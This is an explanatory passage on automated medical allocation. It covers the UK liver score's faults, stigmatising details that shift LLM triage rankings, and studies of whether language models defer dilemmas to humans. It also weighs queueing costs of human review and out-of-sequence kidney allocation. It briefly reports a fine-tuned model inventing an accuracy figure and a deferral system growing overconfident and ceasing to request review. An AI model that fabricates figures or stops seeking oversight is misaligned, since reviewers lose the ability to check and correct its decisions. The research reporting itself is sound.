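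A different fault in the same score would have been much easier to catch. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, using different sources of data, so changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" made the program predict that she would live longer without a transplant. Patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score in its first three years. Neither model looked odd on its own, but running the same patient through both would have revealed the fault. The same test doesn't expose the effect of age, because a 62-year-old could plausibly die sooner than a 28-year-old.

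The age effect was visible in other ways. A patient group told the health service in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people. The developers could also have looked for the effect before the launch. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe simulating the allocation on patients whose records hadn't gone into the models. Narayanan and colleagues believe that, in hindsight, the simulations already gave clear signs that the score wasn't meeting its aims. A table of simulated offers by age and severity would have shown which patients were losing out.

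Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver, and that her doctors couldn't override it and she couldn't appeal. When she asked for an explanation, health service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then came across a web calculator, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, and used it to see how strongly age counted against her. An outsider could find this problem without understanding the formula, by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changed.

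### What the transplant service has changed

According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the transplant service updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022. The update was meant to correct the cancer fault but left the five-year cap in place. In April 2025 the seven patient organisations were still asking whether the correction had worked.

The service then reviewed the whole scheme. A draft from September 2025 recommended that the score stop using age without adjustment and measure patients' need more broadly, that patients be able to appeal, and that there be a public tool for calculating scores. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed these plans but was worried that the service had left previously agreed changes undone for more than five years. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Derek Manas (2025) announced that the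 review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had helped to model the effect of age.

Some younger patients benefited from human discretion in the meantime. According to the British Liver Trust, the score covers only about half of donor livers, those from people who died after a brain injury. Doctors at the nearest transplant centre allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members because the doctors could make up for their disadvantage in the national scheme. It wants the arrangement to continue until a new score has proved fair.

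The liver case suggests a different trigger for faults of this type. The system could regularly compile figures on who gets livers by age, illness and severity, and alert a committee, rather than stop an offer, when a gap between groups exceeds a set size. The committee would then decide what to do about the rule, but it would have to act faster than the committees that received the 2015 warning.

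### One detail in an emergency record

Group figures can also show the effect of ordinary words in a patient's notes. In October 2026 news sites reported that a single stigmatising detail had changed an AI system's priorities in some of 221,556 emergency triage tests. The reports were based on *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*.

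UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study that used real records from two US emergency departments. The researchers paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open language models which of the two was more likely to do so. With neutral records, the models picked the correct patient well above chance. The researchers then added one detail, chosen from 18 kinds, to the summary of the patient who deteriorated, and asked again.

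*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched a model's choice away from her in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent. Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

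A hospital that tested these models only for racial bias would therefore have passed them. Testing for disability bias might have worked better, since the law often treats a long-term psychiatric illness as a disability, but frequent hospital visits aren't a protected characteristic anywhere.

The wording comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because one pair of phrases, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", describes different medical situations, and a doctor would want to know which was true. The result for frequent visitors is harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew that the patient the model had moved down did get worse.

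The system could rank the triage nurse's patients twice, once with the notes as written and once without the suspect details, and call her when the order changes. With effects of this size, it might call her about a manageable number of patients. Someone would first have to list the suspect details, and the effects varied so much between models that a list made for one might not suit another.

### When nobody agrees on the test

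Some dignity constraints are easy to check once a committee has turned them into a rule about facts. A hospital can record that a ventilator belongs to the patient using it, and the program can then block its reassignment. A test for whether an allocation ranks the worth of lives is much harder to write.

For example, a program that searched policies for the phrase "quality of life" would flag uses with different purposes. HHS told hospitals not to assess quality of life, to stop them from treating disabled people's lives as less worth saving. The seven British patient organisations want the liver score to include it so that suffering raises someone's priority. Some people wait for years with constant itching, infections or exhaustion, and their risk of death doesn't reflect how much they need a transplant.

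The British proposal may also do harm. If the score gave points for suffering that a transplant would relieve, a patient with a permanent disability that the transplant wouldn't relieve could rank lower. People would disagree about whether this ranks lives by their quality or treats the person who needs the organ most, and no measurement in either patient's record can settle that.

A hospital could ask a large panel about sample cases in advance, then have its system stop whenever a new case resembles one that divided the panel. The kidney choices that Dickerson and colleagues used show a weakness in this idea. When two patients differed only in how many relatives depended on them, most people favoured the one with more. A critic could say that this ranks patients by their usefulness to others, which a dignity constraint forbids. But the panel members would agree with one another, so the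 system wouldn't stop.

### Whether language models hesitate

A language model can read a case description and, in principle, notice a moral conflict that nobody programmed it to find. Researchers have tested whether models hesitate over such cases, and their results differ widely.

Dickerson and colleagues tested models on 14 choices between two kidney patients who could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Nine choices varied only one of these, and five required a trade-off. Each model answered the whole set 60 times, and the researchers compared the answers with those of earlier human participants. People went against the majority in 17.3 percent of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2 percent (Llama 3.3) to 6.2 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The models also seldom flipped a coin when given the option. Further training on a small set of human decisions brought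 the models' choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, but their uncertainty still didn't follow the human pattern.

The 17.3 percent figure measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have felt certain. Asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times, so a low figure for a model doesn't prove that it overlooks conflicts. The models' rare use of the coin flip is better evidence that they do. All of these models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

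*Act or Escalate?* reports almost the opposite. Its models first predicted whom a person would want a self-driving car to spare in the Moral Machine dilemmas, then had to choose whether to act on the prediction or hand the decision to a human. They handed over 68 to 100 percent of the dilemmas.

The two studies tested mostly different models, but both included Llama 3.3, which suggests that the task and the prompt matter a lot. The kidney prompt asked for a choice between two patients, and a coin flip would still have settled the case. The driving prompt asked directly about consulting a human, after the model had already answered. That human was also the person whose preference the model was trying to guess, so a model could hand over a dilemma because people are hard to predict, without detecting any moral conflict.

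Results from the other tasks in *Act or Escalate?* support this explanation. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule had been in similar cases, and worked out the accuracy at which each model would hand over half the time. This was about 56 percent for a small version of Qwen 3.5 and 81 percent for a larger version. Bigger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, it made the right decision about whether to ask in 87 percent of cases, up from 65 percent.

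Training can almost completely correct a model's threshold for handing over a case. After fine-tuning, the small Qwen model made the right choice in nearly every test, even on a task it hadn't trained on. But those test cases all included a stated accuracy. When it was left out, the model made up a figure, which lowered its score to about 84 percent. A hospital can't supply an accuracy figure for the judgement that using Carla's frailty grade would be unfair.

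### Missed conflicts and false alarms

A model that hands over every dilemma never misses a conflict, and it is no use as a trigger. Any trigger can fail by staying silent when it should stop or by stopping when nothing is wrong, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 allocations and 20 of them involve a real conflict. It could set the same trigger in two ways:

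| Setting | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Share of stops that are real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: stops for 5% of ordinary cases | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Sensitive: stops for 20% of ordinary cases | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |

The sensitive setting catches three more conflicts and raises 147 more false alarms. Most stops are false alarms under either setting because real conflicts are rare. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms in a row may check the next stop less carefully.

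The table depends on knowing which 20 cases are the real conflicts. For a forbidden attribute, the hospital can test the system on invented patients with a known problem and count how many it catches. For a proxy, it can review a year of outcomes, but this identifies cases only after the trigger has missed them. When people disagree about whether a case breaches dignity, they will also disagree about whether the trigger missed anything, so nobody can calculate its error rate.

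### Triggers that discriminate

A trigger can treat groups unequally. Many systems would hand over cases with uncertain predictions, and predictions tend to be less certain for people who are scarce in the training data. Suppose a model is too uncertain about 10 percent of 900 patients from a well-represented group and 30 percent of 100 patients from another. The system sends a person 90 cases from the large group and 30 from the small one. The small group makes up a tenth of the patients but a quarter of the people waiting for a review.

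Sargeant and colleagues examine whether this would be lawful in Britain. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the model's estimate that an event will happen, such as a patient's survival, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 100 percent and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50 percent. A designer picks a threshold, and the system intervenes when entropy is above it. With a threshold of 0.8, it intervenes for every patient whose estimated chance is between about 24 and 76 percent.

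The paper compares two interventions. In selective abstention, the system withholds uncertain predictions and a person decides without them. In selective friction, the person sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. In both case studies, consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, a person makes every final decision.

Neither method is likely to count as direct discrimination, they argue, because uncertainty depends on many things besides a person's group. Abstention could well be indirect discrimination, because the threshold is a neutral rule that would send members of some groups into a slower and less consistent process more often. An organisation would have to show that this was a proportionate way to reduce errors, and that no less harmful method would work. Less harmful methods might include recalibrating the model so that its stated chances were accurate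 for each group, or using friction instead.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction on legal grounds, because everybody goes through the same process and nobody loses the information in the prediction, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions. A yellow flag could encourage a prejudiced reviewer to reject a favourable prediction. The written warnings that a Wisconsin court required with a reoffending score may not have made judges any more sceptical of the score.

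The argument for friction applies only partly to triage. It fits a hospital where staff make every decision. If the system allocates beds by itself in ordinary cases and asks a person about the rest, patients go through two different processes whatever the reviewer sees. Showing the reviewer the prediction would avoid wasting information, but patients in the small group would still wait more often.

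Better data would make the model more certain about that group and reduce the gap. Better data wouldn't help with a trigger that detects conflicts with a limit, like the one for Carla's frailty grade. That trigger stops the system when ignoring the grade would change who gets the bed, so the patients whose cases it delays are mostly frail or disabled, the people the limit was meant to protect.

The hospital could apply a higher threshold to patients from groups for which the system stops too often. Sargeant and colleagues list separate thresholds for each group among the alternatives an organisation should consider. But if the groups differ by race, the system would have to use a patient's race to decide whether a person looks at her case. British law accepts almost no justification for direct discrimination by race.

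## What waiting for a human decision costs

When a trigger holds a case for human review, the patient can get worse while the reviewer reads the file, so asking a person can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

A hospital can weigh the two effects in one sum. Suppose a system makes N decisions and defers a fraction f of them. Each deferred case waits d hours, and each hour adds h to the risk of death of the patient who eventually gets the bed. Review raises the expected number of survivors by g per case, after allowing for reviewers' mistakes. The net number of lives saved is

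N × f × (g − h × d)

Suppose a hospital's system makes 1,000 decisions and defers 10 percent of them to a person. If each deferred patient waits half an hour, and each hour of waiting adds 2 percentage points to the risk of death, the delay leads to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 expected death. Human review must therefore save at least one life per 100 deferred cases to offset the delay.

How many bad allocations reviewers must correct to make up for the wait depends on what is at stake in each case. In the serious conflict between Carla and David, the two possible allocations differed by 0.25 expected lives. If every deferred case were like that, reviewers would have to correct four more bad allocations per 100 cases than they introduced. If the stakes were only 0.05 lives, the smallest loss that stopped the system, they would have to correct 20 more than they introduced. Deferring fewer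 cases at random wouldn't turn a loss into a gain, because N and f affect only the size of the result. The hospital would have to defer cases where review helps more, or make the wait shorter or safer.

The formula leaves out patients further back in the queue. If the bed stands empty for half an hour and three more patients will use it in turn, each of them may also start treatment half an hour late.

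### Why a surge lengthens the wait

A half-hour wait is realistic only if the reviewer keeps up with incoming cases. Suppose one reviewer clears an average of four cases an hour. The simplest standard queue model assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary at random, and that the reviewer takes cases in order. The average time from handover to decision, in hours, is then 1 / (4 − a), where a is the average number of cases arriving per hour.

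| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Lives lost per 100 deferred cases, at 2 points an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 hour | 2 |
| 3.8 | 5 hours | 10 |
| 4 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Increasing the workload by 27 percent, from 3 cases an hour to 3.8, makes the wait five times as long. The average wait takes days of steady demand to reach five hours, so that figure applies more to a pandemic than to a train crash. After a crash, a dozen disputed cases might arrive together, and the last would wait about three hours.

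Deferral is slowest during a surge, when hospitals most want it. While there are spare ventilators, nobody has to choose between patients, so the system has nothing to refer. A surge increases the number of decisions and the share that involve a conflict, and reviewers may fall ill or be sent back to the wards. Vincent (2022), in *Ethical Lessons from an Intensivist's Perspective*, suggests that triage committees may be most useful for developing local guidelines, and warns that they may cause unnecessary delay at the bedside in a pandemic.

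At 3.8 cases an hour, adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time to a decision from five hours to about 19 minutes. If the hospital has nobody to spare, cutting referrals by about a fifth, to 3 an hour, would bring the average back to one hour.

The cuts can be worthwhile even if every review is useful, because each case delays the cases behind it. In the simple model, when three cases arrive per hour, one more case adds about four hours of total waiting. At 3.8 cases per hour, it adds about 100 hours, nearly all of it for other patients. If each hour of waiting raises a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points, those 100 hours lead to two expected deaths, which is more than any choice between two patients could prevent.

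In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show that when reviewers have a queue, the best rule is for the system to hand over a case only if the expected loss from its own error exceeds the loss from asking, including the extra waiting that the case will cause later. The longer the queue, the more likely an error must be before the system asks. They tested the rule on mathematics problems and medical exam questions and assumed that the experts were always right, so the results don't show how well the rule would work in triage.

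Raising the threshold for human review during a surge makes sense for ordinary prediction errors, but it is more troubling for limits on discrimination. With the same claim, Carla would get a human review in a quiet week but lose the bed to David without one in a busy week. A hospital that wants to avoid this has to find more reviewers or apply the limit automatically in the cases it no longer refers.

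The system also gets feedback on its decisions only when an expert reviews the case. Saketos and colleagues found that a version relying on its early estimates could become overconfident and stop requesting reviews, so its mistake would never be corrected. A hospital that refers fewer cases during a surge therefore needs random checks more, though these can wait until the surge is over.

### How dangerous an hour's delay is

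The figure of 2 percentage points an hour is probably too high for most patients waiting for an intensive care bed. In *Impact of delayed admission to intensive care units on mortality*, Cardoso, Grion and colleagues (2011) followed 401 patients at a Brazilian hospital, 69 percent of whom had to wait for a bed, typically for about 18 hours. Each hour of waiting was associated with a 1.5 percent higher risk of dying in intensive care. That increase is relative, and amounts to at most about 0.55 percentage points for any patient. At that rate, a half-hour review breaks even if it saves one life per 360 or so deferred cases.

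But the study included only patients who reached intensive care, so it left out anyone who died waiting. More than half of those who waited were already on a ventilator, so we can learn little from their results about patients who are waiting for one. Someone who has stopped breathing has minutes to live, and no benefit from a review could justify leaving her untreated while someone reads her file.

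Most other studies also find that delay is harmful, but their estimates of the harm differ. Kiekkas, Tzenalis and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality*, combined 34 observational studies and found that the odds of death were 61 percent higher for patients with delayed admission. They rated this evidence as low quality. "Delayed" meant anything from one hour to 24, so the result can't be converted into a risk per hour. Of 18 studies that compared delayed and non-delayed patients after adjusting for other differences between them, six found no significant link between delay and death.

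Studies of delay need to adjust for differences between patients because doctors don't choose at random who waits. Delay can look harmless or even beneficial if doctors admit the sickest patients first, and worse than it is if older patients with more chronic illness wait longer. *ICU admission delays* found that delay did not independently predict death once the researchers had accounted for such differences.

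Harm may also build up unevenly during a wait. *Determining delayed admission to the intensive care unit for mechanically ventilated patients* examined 1,242 patients on ventilators in an emergency department and detected an effect on deaths only after four hours. If that is generally true, a half-hour review does almost no harm, while a five-hour queue does a great deal. Preventing a backlog would then matter much more than hurrying each reviewer.

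The harm from waiting depends largely on the care patients get in the meantime. *Critical emergency medicine unit* found no link between waiting time and death at a hospital where a team provides critical care in the emergency department. *Association between prolonged Emergency Department stay and Intensive Care Unit mortality* studied an Ethiopian hospital where a third of patients waited more than a day, and found higher mortality among those who waited two to three days. A hospital can therefore make deferral safer by treating patients better while they wait, as well as by answering sooner.

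### What kidneys lose while people answer

Organ allocation has long depended on waiting for people to answer. Berry, Görgülü and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, studied US kidney offers from 2018 and 2019. Offering each kidney to one candidate at a time took about 17 hours on average. A quarter of the transplanted kidneys had first been offered to at least 73 candidates.

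A kidney deteriorates slowly in cold storage. Punjala, Logan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 160,000 US transplants in *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*. For kidneys of middling quality, each additional hour raised the risk of later failure by 0.4 to 0.5 percent. Going from 4 hours of storage to 36 reduced the share still working after five years by 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points. If the harm accumulates evenly over those hours, then for every 2,500 to 3,000 half-hour reviews, roughly one fewer kidney would still be working after five years. Older recipients may be more vulnerable. Matuschik, André and colleagues (2026) linked more than 12 hours of storage to higher mortality among them in *Cold ischemia time exceeding 12 hours is a risk factor*.

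These figures cover only transplanted kidneys. The greater danger is that a kidney will wait so long that nobody accepts it. Ashlagi and Roth (2026) note in *Out of Sequence Offers* that refusals because of storage time increase substantially about four hours after surgeons remove the organ. Each refusal takes time, which makes the next one more likely. Staff sometimes skip candidates to break this cycle.

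One reason for the delay is an effort to allocate kidneys more fairly. Since March 2021, US donor kidneys have travelled further under a policy meant to reduce geographic inequality. Punjala and colleagues report that median storage time rose from 17 hours under the previous policy to 19.6 hours.

Asking several people at once saves time. Berry and colleagues simulated a system that predicts how many offers a kidney will need, then sends that many at once with a shared one-hour deadline. If hospitals had given the same answers as before, the average delay would have fallen to 1.6 hours. A more cautious setting took about five hours and sent an average of 14 unnecessary offers per kidney. A triage system could ask three reviewers at once and act on the first answer, but in a surge the duplicated work could lengthen the queue.

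### What to do until someone answers

Organ networks set time limits on offers, so a patient can miss an organ because her hospital was slow to respond. In the United States, the national transplant network gives a hospital one hour to make a final decision once its patient is first in line for an organ (OPTN/UNOS, 2017). UNOS (2018) describes automatic reminders after 10 and 20 minutes if nobody acknowledges the initial offer. In Ontario, an offer generally expires after an hour without a reply, and the organ may go to the next candidate (Trillium Gift of Life Network, *Organ Offer Policies*, 2018).

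A deadline for the human decision doesn't solve the problem if the system then makes a bad decision itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group. An early version waited indefinitely for its user's decision while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

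One solution is to plan a sequence of steps. The software asks a person and waits for a limited time. If necessary, it takes an action with little downside that gives the person more time. It makes the decision itself only when waiting longer would do more harm than a poor choice. In a hospital emergency department, the delaying action might be to ventilate a patient with a portable machine.

If no answer ever comes, the default decides the case. In the serious conflict, a bed would raise Carla's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and David's by 55:

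| Default | Result if nobody answers | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the bed | It stays empty | 0 |
| Give it provisionally to the patient ranked first | David keeps it | 0.55 |
| Apply the limit | Carla gets it | 0.30 |
| Draw lots | Either may get it | 0.425 |

If reviewers miss the deadline in a fifth of cases, the hospital's choice of default settles a fifth of its conflicts.

Holding the resource suits an irreversible decision, such as a transplant, as long as the wait is short. It keeps every option open for the reviewer but disadvantages other patients. US hospitals could once accept two livers for one patient and choose between them later. Hunter (2023), in *Modify Organ Offer Acceptance Limit*, counted 811 such cases in 18 months. Nearly 70 percent of the patients with two offers were in the most urgent groups, but 80 percent of the livers they turned down went to less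 urgent patients, because staff had to find a new recipient quickly. Since 29 May 2024, hospitals have been limited to one accepted offer per patient for each type of organ, according to UNOS's *Coming soon*.

Giving the resource provisionally works best when staff can take it back without much harm, for example by moving a stable patient from intensive care to a well-equipped ward. White, Cardenas and Nates (2017) explain in *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* that, under US critical care guidelines, it is better to admit some patients who may not need intensive care than to refuse some who do. They also warn that admitting patients who may not need it can be catastrophic for later patients when beds are scarce. Provisional beds therefore need a fixed time for review; otherwise they are allocated first come, first served.

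Applying the limit is a reasonable default when wrongly breaching it would be worse than wrongly delaying the use of the disputed criterion, and when nobody could undo the breach. But this default lets a reviewer who favours the limit get the result she wants by not answering.

Drawing lots takes seconds and gives neither side a reason to miss the deadline. Vincent rejects lotteries for intensive care because no two patients are identical, but the reviewers already know that Carla and David differ. They disagree about whether the difference may count. A draw is a fair way to settle the dispute when the organ will soon be unusable, if the hospital accepts the expected loss of life.

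### Taking back a ventilator

Giving David the ventilator provisionally gets him through the wait safely, but the allocation may not be reversible. Although staff can disconnect the machine in a minute, he will die when they do if he can't breathe without it. If the decision then favors Carla, doctors have to end treatment that is keeping him alive.

Many medical ethicists see no moral difference between withdrawing a treatment and never starting it. They would argue that if Carla has the stronger claim to the treatment at noon, she keeps that claim even though David's ambulance arrived at eleven.

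The usual examples of justified withdrawal involve patients who refuse treatment or no longer benefit from it, whereas David wants the ventilator and is likely to survive with it. By withdrawing it, doctors would be acting against him for someone else's sake, which is close to what Germany's former ban on ex-post triage prohibited. He and his family may also have relied on the treatment continuing.

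Telling them at the start that the ventilator is provisional answers the complaint about reliance. Vincent describes a similar practice, the time-limited trial, in which doctors set goals for a treatment and may withdraw it if the patient doesn't meet them. But a reviewer might decide against David while he is meeting every goal, so his consent to a trial wouldn't cover that decision. The reviewer may also find it so hard to take the machine away that she confirms the system's first decision. A hospital should try to use a spare or portable ventilator during the wait and leave the disputed one unassigned until the reviewer decides.

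### Whether a hearing is worth a life

A hospital that counted only survivors would stop asking for human review whenever the delay would lose more lives than the review would save. In disputes about values, the review itself may reduce the number of survivors. A reviewer who gives Carla the bed because using her frailty grade is unfair lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.25, and the delay lowers it further. The formula leaves out two benefits of the review. The hospital has avoided ranking Carla lower because of her disability, and someone has considered her case and can explain the decision.

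People who would allow this trade can point out that hospitals already make similar ones. Asking a patient for consent before urgent surgery takes time and slightly increases the danger, but few people think surgeons should skip it when the patient can answer. The loss of life also occurs whether or not the hospital discusses it. If reviewing 100 cases leads to one additional death, the hospital has accepted an average loss of 0.01 lives per review, and patients can object to that figure only if they know it.

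Others reject the trade because the person who dies waiting loses everything, and 99 other people's hearings don't compensate him. Supporters of a dignity constraint may also reject it, but because a protection that is dropped once it causes enough deaths would fail in a surge, when waits are longest. So people who agree that lives and dignity can't be exchanged may still disagree completely about whether to stop the system.

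Those who think the hospital owes Carla a hearing have a partial answer. A death from delay is a side effect, so the hospital isn't using the patient who dies as a means. But it can foresee the death and often prevent it, for example by paying for a second reviewer. If the hospital has a duty to hold the hearing, that duty includes providing enough staff to hold it quickly.

If every deferred case is between a disabled patient and someone else, and reviewers side with each equally often, disabled patients also bear about half the risk from waiting, though they may be a much smaller share of all patients. A disability organisation could reasonably prefer a fixed limit that takes effect immediately.

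Even someone who cares only about survival has a reason to look beyond the cases under review. Ashlagi and Roth warn that the appearance of unfairness can undermine trust in organ donation, though they don't estimate how many donors might be lost as a result. Hunter notes that staff may be offering up to eight organs at once, so losing one donor family's consent could lead to more deaths than the half-hour delays in the example.

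## Whether people decide the handed-over cases better

A hospital that makes patients wait for a human decision needs that decision to be better than the system's. The largest body of real-world evidence on this comes from US organ transplants, where staff overrule a computer's ranking thousands of times a year. In one case from a New York Times investigation, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), a kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down the list than the man whose turn it was.

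### Who may depart from the organ list

The list, called a match run, ranks patients by medical urgency, distance and other factors (HHS, 2025). For kidneys, rank depends mainly on waiting time, with priority for children and for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. Staff at the 55 regional organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, make the offers.

*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when staff decide that a kidney will be hard to place. They stop following the ranked list and offer the kidney to a hospital they expect to accept it. That hospital can give it to any of its patients, whatever their rank, and the hospitals that were skipped may never learn about it.

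Federal rules allow much less than this. If the intended patient can't use an organ the hospital has already received, the hospital may give it to another suitable patient so that it isn't wasted. *Staying Compliant*, a notice from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the transplant system, makes clear that only hospitals may do this. Procurement organisations must follow the list.

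Another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, judges procurement organisations partly by how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. It told them that the constraints of the allocation system did not excuse failing to place a usable organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules, pointed this out in a plan it drew up for the government in 2025. Staff who skipped patients may therefore have been breaking the allocation rules to meet the agency's targets.

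### The second kidney from the same donor

When staff depart from the normal order, they usually justify it by saying that the kidney is hard to place. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation on pairs of kidneys from the same donor, so the donor's age, health and cause of death were the same for both. If staff placed one kidney in the normal order, the donor's condition can't easily explain why they abandoned that order for the other.

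The study covered US transplants from 2020 to 2024. Donors with at least one out-of-sequence kidney supplied 15,602 transplanted kidneys, of which 11,289 were out of sequence. In 2024, out-of-sequence transplants made up 22.6 percent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Staff also switched away from the list much sooner, at a median position of 466 in 2020 and 29 in 2024. The number of hospitals that had received an offer before the switch fell much less. Where the donor's other kidney had gone in sequence, the median fell from 14 hospitals to 10, so staff were still trying several hospitals before they left the list.

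In 4,313 pairs, one kidney went in sequence and the other out of sequence. Their recipients differed:

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Male | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
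| Median hours the kidney spent in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

These gaps can appear even if nobody preferred white or male patients. Patients far down a list that ranks mainly by waiting time have usually spent less time on dialysis. Women are more likely than men to have the antibodies that give a patient priority, often because of a pregnancy, so skipping the top of the list tends to skip women. A hospital could pick at random from its lower-ranked patients and still produce part of the difference, though the patients who lost their turn are worse off whatever the cause.

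The departures didn't clearly lead to better results either. After adjusting for differences between the recipients, Yu and colleagues found a 16 percent lower death rate among people who received out-of-sequence kidneys, but the plausible range ran from 30 percent lower to 2 percent higher. The comparison also leaves out the people whom staff skipped.

The choice of hospital is also puzzling. If staff feared that nobody would take the second kidney, the obvious step was to offer it to the hospital that had just accepted the first, but only 14.8 percent of the second kidneys went there in 2024. Over the whole period, the second kidneys travelled a median of 171 nautical miles when they went to a different hospital, compared with 99 when they went to the same one.

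Some of this may have an innocent explanation. A hospital might not want to risk two kidneys from a doubtful donor, and the national data don't record damage to an individual kidney. Surgeons often prefer the left kidney because its vein is longer, and the out-of-sequence kidney was the right kidney in 58 percent of the pairs, so it may have been the one that the first hospital chose to leave. Because the study includes only transplanted kidneys, it can't show how many out-of-sequence kidneys would have gone unused if staff had kept to the list.

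### What hospital doctors did with their discretion

Doctors at transplant hospitals have much more information about their patients than the matching program uses, so the cases where they depart from its ranking are a better test of whether human knowledge improves a ranking. Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, looked for such cases among 27,793 kidney transplants from 2015 to 2018. They had to infer them from the timing of hospitals' replies. They counted a transplant as discretionary if the hospital declined the kidney for at least four of its own higher-ranked patients at once, and did so at the same time as, or after, it showed interest for the patient who got the kidney. After excluding cases with an obvious medical reason, such as a child donor, they found 1,968 discretionary transplants, about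 7 percent.

After adjustment, the chosen patients were no more likely than other recipients to be alive with a working kidney a year later, and skipped patients who eventually got a transplant didn't survive better for having waited. The doctors may have thought that the skipped patients could wait for a better kidney and that the chosen patient could not, but these outcomes don't support that reasoning. Patients who were skipped at least once had also waited longer for their first offer, an average of 1.6 years compared with 1.4 years for everyone else.

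One year is a short follow-up for a transplanted kidney, and the chosen patients tended to be older and to receive poorer kidneys. Equal survival doesn't show that the doctors ranked patients better than the list did, though a doctor could reasonably call it a success if the kidney would otherwise have gone to nobody.

Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation*, give a more favourable account of one hospital, the University of Wisconsin's. Of 498 kidney recipients, 89 received out-of-sequence kidneys. These recipients were older than the others and had waited an average of 996 days instead of 1,399. The two groups did not differ significantly by race or sex, although women were 29 percent of the out-of-sequence recipients and 36 percent of the rest. Survival over four years was similar. The hospital may have chosen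 well, but the out-of-sequence group is so small that the study could easily have missed a gap like the national one.

### Whether departures save organs

The best defence of out-of-sequence allocation is that skipping fifty people does them no harm if all of them would have refused the kidney, and does a great deal of good if the kidney would have spoiled while it was being offered to them. This defence can be checked against the number of organs that go unused.

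At first sight, the figures contradict the defence that out-of-sequence allocation keeps kidneys from being discarded. Between 2020 and 2023, out-of-sequence transplants rose from 2 to 16 percent of kidney transplants from deceased donors, and the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8 percent, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). HRSA adds that the procurement organisations that depart from the list most often also tend to have the most unused organs, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support the defence.

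An organisation whose donors are older and sicker will have more unused kidneys and more reason to depart from the list to place kidneys quickly. Departures could therefore help even if the organisations that make more of them also have more unused kidneys. OPTN's plan cites research by Joel Adler and colleagues, which found that organisations with more departures also had more low-quality kidneys. A fair comparison would need similar kidneys that differed only in whether staff had kept to the list.

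The figures for good kidneys are more damaging. He, Thomas and Reed (2026) report in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* that surgeons transplanted about 97 percent of the kidneys with the best quality scores in the year to October 2024. But 8 percent of those transplants were out of sequence, and it is hard to believe that most of those kidneys would otherwise have gone unused.

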